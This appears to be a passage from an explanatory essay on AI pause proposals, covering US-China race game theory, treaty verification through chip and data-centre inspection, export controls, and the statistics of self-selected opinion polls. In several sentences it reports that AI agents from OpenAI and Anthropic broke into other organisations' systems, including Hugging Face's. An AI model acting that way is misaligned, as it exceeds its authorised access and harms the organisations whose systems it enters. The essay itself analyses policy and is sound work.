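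Readers on LessWrong worried that people would quote the paper as support for rushing AI development. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral standpoint, that of people now alive, and would not endorse it as the whole truth. In a 2003 paper, he had considered all possible future people instead and concluded that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

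### Whether a pause would end

Some opponents of a pause, such as wolajacy, fear that investors would leave and a long stagnation would follow. Katja Grace doubts this, and the history of AI mostly supports her. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990 because AI systems had failed to do what their makers promised. After a legal pause, companies would still have products that work, customers who pay for them, and the weights of the best models.

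Wolajacy could still be right about a milder version. Investors are paying for models that do not exist yet, and some would sell if the law delayed those models indefinitely. Companies that had borrowed to build data centers might fail, and specialists might move to other fields. Progress could then take some years to regain its old speed. But a collapse in investment would also reduce the overhang, because few new chips would be available when training resumed. In the earlier example, halving the hardware budget over the two years would cancel out the improvement in chips, and if research on methods had stopped as well, there would be almost no jump. An opponent of a pause can reasonably worry about either outcome but should not give both full weight.

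Politics is a more plausible reason for a pause to last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett thought there was a considerable chance that any pause would become an indefinite ban in practice. He pointed to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that people pass to their children, which governments may never lift unless the bans become impossible to enforce. His other examples were the halt to above-ground nuclear tests and nuclear regulation so strict that companies nearly stopped building plants for decades.

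David Manheim mostly accepted Barnett's claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he was not convinced that governments would keep a policy in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was pointless. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary because cheaper chips and better methods would eventually make it ineffective. Alexander tried drastic limits on compute in an online forecasting tool that put the arrival of transformative AI in 2040, and he could not push the date beyond 2070. This only partly reassured him, and he remarked that few people a century ago would have believed that California could effectively stop building houses.

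Few voters miss human cloning, one of Barnett's precedents, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI, and patients, investors and generals would all have reasons to want the next model. That makes an accidental permanent ban less likely than his list suggests. But Bostrom describes how one could happen even if everyone intended to resume development. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may feel that another year of safety work is worth it, and feel the same a year later. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, each new group will have a personal reason to wait.

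The rules for restarting matter more than the announced length of a pause. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) pointed out that Sanders had left both open when he first took his proposal to Fox News. His bill has since tied the restart to the new department's staffing and rules. That condition is easy to check, but it has little to do with whether the next model is safe. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to pay for staff, or end it in months with the technical problems unsolved. Christiano's condition, that model weights and research secrets be secure, is more relevant to the danger and gives companies that want to resume a reason to secure them.

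In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace (2026) thinks the greater danger is waiting too long to begin. She rejects the idea that the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing and that governments should therefore save them for the critical moment. She argues that nobody can stop a whole industry at the exact moment a pause becomes important. An earlier pause would also create the machinery for later ones and show the public that institutions can control technology, so people would not be trying to pause for the first time when it matters most.

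Commenters on her post were divided. One thought an early pause was about equally likely to make a later one easier or harder. Another pointed to the pandemic measures of 2020, which taught scientists a good deal but left behind an organised opposition. Bostrom lists the same danger, that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse another when it is needed. The comparison with the pandemic is imperfect because a halt to frontier training would disrupt far fewer lives than a lockdown did. But whether the first pause made the second easier would depend on what the first had achieved. A short pause with a published list of tasks, a fixed end date and a staged restart would be a fairer trial than an open-ended one. Congress would then have to vote to extend it, and supporters of an extension would have to say what they still needed to do.

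## Whether rivals would slow down too, and how anyone would know

If one country slows down and its rival does not, the rival may build the dangerous system instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent relied on this argument in September when he ruled out a pause. Its strength depends on what each side would gain by racing and whether either could catch the other cheating.

### Two ways to score the race

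Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. They could be companies or countries. Each outcome gives each developer a score, and higher is better. In the tables below, A's score comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A scores 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American AI companies.

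Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a catastrophe caused by the racer's AI would hit the racer too.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should still race if it expects B to race. But if B slows, A now does better by slowing as well. Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will slow. Slowing is then worth 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is better when

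3p > 1 + p,

which means when p is above 50%. This is an assurance game: each player wants to cooperate and needs only enough assurance that the other will.

Good evidence that China would slow down gives the United States a reason to do the same in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country does best by racing while its rival slows down. Two people who argue about whether to trust Beijing may actually disagree about how dangerous it would be to win the race.

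Risk estimates show roughly where the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Suppose that a lone racer scores 0 if its AI causes a catastrophe and 4 otherwise. If the chance of catastrophe is x, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − x) on average, which falls to 3 when x is 25% and to 2 when x is 50%. With these scores, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who puts the risk below 25% and an assurance game for anyone who puts it higher. If the risk is only slightly above 25%, A needs very strong assurance that B will slow. At a risk of 30%, for example, A should slow only if it is more than 83% sure that B will.

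A fuller version would also lower the score for both racing, since two hurried developers are hardly safer than one. If that score were 0.5 and racing alone were worth 2, A would need to be only one-third confident that B would slow down too.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma, as does Marc Andreessen's statement that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen's statement in an account of how technology executives promoted the idea of a race to politicians. The executives had commercial reasons to promote the idea, but it could still be true.

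For Yudkowsky and Soares, at the other extreme, a country gains nothing by racing even against a rival that races.

Dario Amodei is harder to classify because he takes seriously both the catastrophe that might hit a lone racer and the 0 that a country gets if it slows alone. He thinks careless development could be disastrous, but TechRadar's 2026 feature *Pacing The Frontier* also quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

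### How much time a lead provides

Amodei says that pacing AI development could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. If democracies may slow down on their own only while they stay ahead, they can't delay for longer than their lead. With a six-month lead, they could delay for about six months, and any longer delay would need China's agreement.

Nobody has measured precisely how far the United States is ahead of China in AI. Trump says it is ahead "by a lot". In a worked example, the AI Futures Project put the gap at six months, based on informed judgment. The lead in chips is easier to establish. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute. He estimates that the specific safety rules people were asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%.

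The value of a lead is also unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should cover and how long it would have to last. He also doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and engineering talent matter too.

A leading country that stops AI development might stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. In its illustrative scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own slower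 research.

The extra time disappears if the follower has as much compute as the leader. The follower then catches up in 4.4 months, less than the original gap, because compute keeps growing and the follower has more of it than the leader had at the same stage.

The 81% is derived from the model's assumptions, not measured. The newsletter post *America First* suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, American companies might be able to slow the whole frontier by coordinating among themselves, and still keep their lead. The White House has accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, that would support this hopeful view, but the post calls the idea speculation.

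In Gan's model, if the follower keeps racing, making the leader wait before using each new AI model for AI research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's. The wait slows the leader mainly at the end, when its models are already powerful, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which many people would reject, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But the result gives Amodei a reason to want China to adopt a similar speed limit.

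### Pausing alone and pausing together

A unilateral pause begins regardless of what other countries do, while a conditional pause begins only if the main rivals accept the same limits and ends if they break them. Critics often argue against a unilateral pause when responding to people who proposed a conditional one.

Alexander writes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. He cites PauseAI, which he considers the most extreme campaign group of its kind. The group says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty," and that China would have to sign too. The objection that China would race ahead applies to that proposal only if China refused to sign or cheated.

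Critics have some grounds for the confusion. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start in the United States without waiting for other countries. People who call for an international pause may also never say what the United States should do if China refuses. The AI Futures Project says American development would resume if, after a serious attempt at a deal, China seemed determined to race. Advocates who would rather stop alone than race should say so, because their opponents already suspect it.

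Companies have made short unilateral stops without much harm to their position. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training new models in July after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because those stops were brief and came in the same month, they are weak evidence that either company would stop for a year while the other continued.

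A conditional pause can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country promises to slow down as long as the other does, and each can see immediately what the other is doing. Then neither can race alone, so the only outcomes left are slowing together, worth 3, and racing together, worth 1.

In practice, inspectors need time to notice cheating. If the scores in the prisoner's dilemma are monthly, a country that cheats from the start of a two-year pause scores 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 1 a month once both are racing. If the rival finds out after d months, the cheating country's total is 4d + (24 − d), compared with 72 for keeping the agreement. Cheating scores higher only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months.

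That calculation assumes the rival can still respond. A country that gains a decisive advantage before it is caught cheating can keep scoring 4. Inspectors must therefore detect cheating early enough to leave the other country time to restart its own programme. Gan calls this time the response window. In his model, countries can sustain an agreement when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

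Rival powers have agreed before to limits that the parties could check. Gan points to the American and Soviet limits on strategic weapons, and to the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A pause between two leading AI powers would have few parties and high stakes, and both make cooperation easier. But arms control agreements are rare, and Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman that helps explain why: inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that a rival could use in war.

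### What China has said and agreed to

China's first public reaction to the calls for a slowdown in September was hostile. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition".

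Much of the criticism concerned the measures Amodei's essay paired with the slowdown. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. The tension Xiang identified is real, because measures that widen the lead make a unilateral slowdown safer but also make Beijing more likely to see a proposed agreement as a trap.

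China had been more open to talks a few weeks earlier. According to the Center for American Progress, its state broadcaster published a post setting two conditions, which many people read as Beijing's terms. The United States should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules bind its own companies equally. The think tank argues that Washington has mostly met the second condition because it has restricted American models more than Chinese ones. It also quotes a speech in which Xi said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

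It bases its case for talks on self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power above all else, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it can control Chinese companies, so it has more reason to fear an American company that rushes out a dangerous model. If its leaders see the danger this way, they are playing the assurance game.

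There are good reasons to doubt that China would slow down too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department expert on arms control notes that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but he thinks it has little willingness to make strong commitments and keep them. A government can give a speech about human control without committing to anything, and it can sincerely fear rogue AI while hoping that only its rival will slow down.

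The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed on little that would limit AI development. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

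The channel could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But each country would decide for itself what to report, so the channel does nothing to verify a pause. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi agreed on in November may do more, depending on what they contain.

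Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat could give Beijing a reason to sign, but a government that signs under pressure also has more reason to cheat. The gap may be easier to bargain over if the agreement lets China use models as good as America's while both countries stop building better ones, but the United States would then give up the lead that Amodei and Trump want to keep.

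### Export controls

In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow more chip sales to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts" and said the United States was giving away its advantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Trump did not seem to have received anything in return. But in November 2026 the administration sought to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

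Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Epoch AI, a research group, has attributed about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. Delivering the whole order would nearly triple China's total. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so chip sales on this scale could shorten the time a lead provides.

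Anthropic wants democracies to keep their lead in compute, which it considers the most important ingredient in building frontier models. AI Frontiers proposes a compromise that would hold the American advantage at a fixed level by tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make for itself.

Controls could also make an agreement harder to reach and verify. China was already building its own chip industry, but the controls gave it more reason to hurry. Within a year of one tightening, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for a Huawei phone that the rules were meant to block, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. If China makes all of its own AI chips, Washington will lose a bargaining tool and an easy way of knowing how many China has.

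### What inspectors could count

A treaty needs limits that outsiders can check. Inspectors could count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and examine the records of large training runs, though they could not count researchers' ideas. Most proposals start with chips because very few companies can make them.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. If inspectors watched these few suppliers, they could record each new chip and track it to a registered data centre. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that factories are the only practical place to apply controls, because data centres, unlike chip factories, are easy to hide.

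Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden facilities is their weakest part. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them and could attribute many of the others at least roughly, but perhaps a million remain unaccounted for. Its list of very large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though Epoch did not try to find smaller data centres.

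Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. Analysts often measure a data centre by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match its computing power. One with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Below that size, a data centre looks increasingly like any other commercial building. In one test, a detection program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively hid its facilities, inspectors could not rule out sites of up to 100,000 H100s.

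Whether that is good enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit, and the proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would limit a training run to 10^24 operations. Another proposal and the Sanders and Casar bill set the limit at 10^25, and two other proposals set it at 10^27.

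An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, a site with 10,000 of them would need about three days for a training run of 10^24 operations, a month for 10^25 and eight years for 10^27. A site of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, so a treaty with the strictest of these limits cannot rely on satellites alone. Scher and colleagues propose that governments move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.

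In those data centres, inspectors could check which programs the chips were running. The proposals include cameras, sensors on power and network cables, and repeating part of a declared training run to check the company's description of it. Countries that still did not trust one another could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though they could then neither use AI nor develop it.

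It is harder to see how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their technical analysis. Some AI chips sit in military facilities, and generals on both sides would probably resist showing them to a rival's inspectors, which may stop a treaty before any technical problem does.

### Krueger's proposal to change the chips

David Krueger and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, which would rely less on monitoring and more on hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. A company or government that stole or smuggled these chips could not use them to build a better model. Krueger says this would work without the need to trust China, and would not wreck the American economy, since people could keep using AI.

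Under the proposal, governments would still have to deal with existing chips. Krueger says they could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Of 20.2 million chips, that would leave at most about 20,000 unaccounted for, far fewer than the million or so missing from public records. To get the number that low, governments would have to use customs records, inspections and intelligence. Even 20,000 chips would be worrying in one place, but they would be much less useful for a large training run if they were scattered in small groups among many owners.

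A more basic difficulty is that a model running on inference-only chips can still do AI research. It could not train its successor on those chips, but it could design better methods for anyone who still had chips that could train models. The list of approved models would therefore have to exclude those that are good at AI research, and many models now in use help with it.

### How better methods weaken a limit

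A limit on compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares.

The range is wide enough to allow very different conclusions. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes finding every relevant data centre as quite possible as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, it will need 10,000 in about two years. If they become 60 times as efficient each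 year, it will need 10,000 in about seven months, and inspectors will then have to search for sites at the limit of what satellites can find.

Governments can lower the limit as methods improve, but each reduction affects more companies and more harmless work. They could also restrict research on the methods, which Barnett thinks would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors might interview them regularly and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. This would stop working if AI systems could do the research instead.

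More chips also weaken an agreement, even if methods don't improve. In Gan's scenario, both countries keep adding compute while not training better models, so either could break out faster each month. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Gan finds that the agreement can hold for about 19 months. If both countries also did verified safety research, it could hold for 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

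Those numbers come from assumed payoffs and should not guide a treaty. The trend they show is plausible, though, and it is a problem for long pauses. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040. For a five-year pause to last in Gan's model, inspection would have to become much cheaper or faster. Alternatively, the two countries could stop adding chips that can train AI, as Krueger proposes, which would remove the growth in compute that shortens the response window.

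### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Max Hodak said at the DealBook Summit that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026). *AI pause will likely backfire* had raised a similar worry in the 2023 debate. It argued that enforcing a pause risked a permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

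The objection seems exaggerated if the limit covers only the largest training runs. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The true number is probably higher, but inspectors could visit that many sites. Cryptographic methods could also let a company prove what kind of training it had done without revealing its data, but engineers have not finished developing them.

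Stricter proposals come closer to what Hodak fears, though inspecting a university's computers is still very different from following its students. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which a university laboratory or a small company might own. Clusters this small would add many more sites to the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

Restrictions on research would intrude much further. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automatic classifiers on everything people ask AI models and every answer, to detect forbidden research. Companies already scan requests for misuse, but under a treaty governments would decide what to look for and would need proof that nobody had escaped the scan. People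 tell these models about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions, so such a system would be very useful to a government that wanted to abuse it.

According to the same study, this might achieve little because the classifiers work only on monitored chips. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they had found nearly every relevant cluster. A government could end up reading its citizens' conversations while a rival did the forbidden research in an undeclared facility.

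Supporters of a pause can cite the difficulty of verification as a reason to act early. Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because waiting until the danger is obvious would require far more surveillance. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Its owner cannot prove to other countries that every copy is gone, so inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters in case someone ran it.

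That reply is strong if such models are coming soon and a government would impose the harsher controls later. It is weaker for someone who agrees with Ege Erdil that full automation is probably more than a decade away, because an early pause would then have to last a long time. As methods improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller sites and eventually researchers. A treaty could limit the intrusion by barring inspectors from reading what users write.

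## Polls of podcast listeners and social media followers

Several arguments about a pause depend on what the public wants. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it, and Katja Grace and her critics disagree about how much of a pause voters would tolerate. Podcast hosts, magazines and people with many followers often poll their own audiences, which is the cheapest way to find out what people think. These polls count only the audience members who choose to answer. Statisticians call this self-selection, and it biases the results when people's opinions affect whether they answer.

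### What 53 listeners chose

Paul Roetzer and Mike Kaput host The Artificial Intelligence Show, a weekly podcast. Their company, SmarterX, also runs AI courses for individuals and businesses. On November 18, 2025, they released episode 180, *GPT-5.1, AI That Brings Back the Dead*, and gave listeners a week to answer a short online survey. One question was "What should be the primary focus for advanced AI development right now?"

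SmarterX's *78% Favor a Balanced Approach to AI Development (Informal Survey)* gives the results as percentages of 53 respondents, which readers can easily convert to numbers of people.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced approach, developing safety and capabilities in parallel | 79.2% | 42 |
| Prioritizing safety, containment and human control | 13.2% | 7 |
| Accelerating capabilities as fast as possible | 3.8% | 2 |
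| Slowing development | 1.9% | 1 |

That makes 52 people, so one respondent either skipped the question or gave some other answer.

The poll gives no basis for ranking acceleration and slowing down by support. Acceleration's percentage is twice as high, but only because two respondents chose it and one chose slowing down, which is the most even split possible among three people. If equal numbers of listeners favoured the two options, three of those listeners picked at random would put acceleration ahead half the time. Even if the hosts had picked all 53 respondents at random, up to about 10% of the audience might have favoured slowing down, and anywhere from under 1% to 13% might have favoured acceleration.

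The 78% in the headline also doesn't match any number of people out of 53, since 41 would be 77% and 42 would be 79%. Forty-two out of 54 does round to 78%. People can still answer past surveys on SmarterX's *AI Pulse* page, so a late response may explain the difference.

A more important problem is that the hosts generalise from their listeners to professionals. Their post opens with "a striking consensus among professionals", although its headline includes the words "Informal Survey" and the methods note at the end describes "a self-selected sample of listeners who choose to participate". SmarterX supports the broader claim by pointing out that the respondents work for organisations of very different sizes. Sixteen came from organisations with fewer than ten employees and nine from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. That variety does not make them typical of professionals,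 most of whom have never heard the show. People who follow a weekly podcast about AI have probably already decided that AI is useful, so few of them are likely to want it stopped. The word "balanced" probably attracted some answers too.

Turnout was low even for the show. Episodes get around 11,000 downloads in their first week, so the poll got about one response for every 200 downloads. According to the methods note, a few hundred people usually respond, although the hosts said on another episode of the SmarterX podcast that the usual number is 100 to 150.

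### Why the margin of error does not apply

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error with their results. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 79.2% of 53 respondents favour a balanced approach, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Someone might therefore report that 79% of listeners favour a balanced approach, plus or minus 11 points.

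That would be a mistake, because the formula only measures how much results would vary by chance if a pollster repeatedly drew 53 listeners at random. In a random draw, listeners' opinions have no effect on their odds of being picked. These listeners decided for themselves whether to answer, and the 11 points do not include any error that this caused.

Without assumptions about why people answered, the poll provides almost no information about the views of the rest of the audience. If each download counts as one listener, which is only roughly right, 10,947 listeners did not answer. The share of the whole audience that favoured a balanced approach could then be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of those listeners favoured it, to 99.9%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires some knowledge of who answers surveys like this one.

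### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how self-selection produces error. He wanted to know when a huge but haphazard collection of data is better than a small random sample.

Give every member of the audience two numbers. X is 1 if the person holds a certain opinion and 0 if not. R is 1 if the person answers the poll and 0 if not. Let f be the share of the audience who answer, which is the average of R. The poll's result is then the average of R × X divided by f, and its error is

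poll result − true share = (average of RX − f × average of X) / f.

The part in brackets is the covariance of answering and opinion. A covariance equals the correlation between two things multiplied by both of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). So

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the poll and holding the opinion, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and shrinks as people come to agree. The middle term depends on the share of the audience that didn't answer. The identity is algebraic and holds for any poll whose respondents answer honestly. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average.

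For the podcast poll, f is 53/11,000, or about 0.0048, and the middle term is 14.4. Suppose that listeners were evenly split on some question and that ρ was 0.05. The error would be

0.05 × 14.4 × 0.5 = 0.36,

or 36 points, so an evenly divided audience would appear to be split 86 to 14. A random sample of two people has a typical error of about 35 points. The 53 answers would therefore be worth about as much as two random ones.

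A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between people's views and whether they answered would be close to the maximum for this poll, though it sounds negligible. When so few people answer, ρ can reach only about 0.07 on an evenly split question, and only if everyone who answers is on the same side. A ρ of 0.05 means that people on one side were about six times as likely to answer as people on the other, and smaller imbalances still bias the result substantially.

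| How many times likelier one side is to answer | ρ | Poll result when opinion is evenly split | Random sample of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.014 | 60 to 40 | 25 people |
| 2 | 0.023 | 67 to 33 | 9 people |
| 3 | 0.035 | 75 to 25 | 4 people |
| 6 | 0.050 | 86 to 14 | 2 people |

Meng points out that nobody can work out ρ from the poll alone, because the results include only people who answered. Working it out requires outside information, such as an election result.

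Forty-two respondents chose the balanced approach and 11 did not. If self-selection produced this majority and supporters of the balanced approach were really a minority of the audience, they would need to have been about four times as likely to answer as everyone else. That seems unlikely, since people with strong views usually have more reason to answer a poll than people in the middle. So most listeners probably preferred a balanced approach to the other options. This reasoning does not support a claim about professionals in general.

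### Why more votes do not help

Suppose that 530 listeners had answered instead of 53, and that one side was still six times as likely to answer. An evenly split audience would still appear to be split 86 to 14, an error of 36 points. But the usual margin of error would shrink to about 3 points, so the wrong answer would look more reliable. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

His main example is the American presidential election of 2016. He roughly guessed that all the polls in the final weeks together collected answers from about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Using a large academic survey, he estimated ρ for Trump supporters at about −0.005. In an evenly divided electorate, that would mean that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. This difference would make the 2.3 million answers no more accurate than a random sample of about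 400.

A larger poll on AI produced nearly the opposite result to the podcast's. In September 2025 the science news site Live Science asked its readers whether to stop AI before it became a threat. According to Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of the 1,787 respondents wanted to stop AI development immediately, 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. In the podcast's poll ten weeks later, only one of the 53 listeners chose to slow AI development.

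Readers reached the question through a Live Science article, *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, which warned that AI might become able to "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". The podcast poll had a different audience, wording and options, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap between the results. Either side of the debate could cite the poll it prefers. Live Science had 34 times as many respondents, but that doesn't make its result closer to what the public thinks.

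### The Literary Digest in 1936

Unlike polls about AI policy, election polls can be checked against an actual result. The most famous failure is the 1936 poll by the Literary Digest, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections. It mailed about 10 million cards to voters and got back nearly 2.4 million. The magazine's *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) gave the totals "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Alf Landon, the Republican, had 57% of the cards for the two main candidates.

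Franklin Roosevelt then won 62.5% of the two-party vote, nearly 20 points more than his share of the returned cards. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than a tenth of a point. By the same arithmetic as before, the cards were about as accurate as a random sample of six voters. The pollsters George Gallup and Archibald Crossley used far smaller samples and correctly forecast a Roosevelt victory, as Time reported before the result was known, though Gallup's last poll put Roosevelt about seven points too low.

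Textbooks usually blame the magazine's mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. In the Depression, people with telephones and cars tended to be richer and more Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested this explanation with a Gallup survey from May 1937. Gallup's interviewers asked people whether they had received a Digest card, whether they had sent it back, and how they had voted.

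Lusinchi estimates that Roosevelt had the support of 56.6% of the people on the mailing list, but only 42.9% of those who replied. The magazine would therefore have named the right winner if everyone had replied. The list caused about 6 points of the error, and differences in who replied caused nearly 14. Almost a third of Landon's supporters sent their cards back, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

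This evidence has weaknesses. Gallup's interviewers chose people to fill quotas rather than at random, and far too many of those people said they had returned a card. Lusinchi corrected for this, partly by making assumptions. But the magazine's polls in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown support the same conclusion. It sent cards to between a third and all of the registered voters in these cities, rich and poor, and got the same results as it did nationally. In Chicago only one in five replied, and most of those who did were Republicans.

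Landon's supporters probably replied more often because they were angrier. Many of them detested the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic reforms, and could say so on a free postcard. Someone who thinks AI will kill their children, or that safety rules will ruin their business, has a similar reason to answer a poll that others ignore.

The editors had already noticed this problem in 1932, when their cards in Massachusetts and Rhode Island "somehow failed to come back in adequate quantity" from Democratic voters. They overrode their own figures for the two states and were right. In 1936 they again suspected the figures there, this time as too favourable to Landon, but they still predicted that he would win both states, and Roosevelt carried them.

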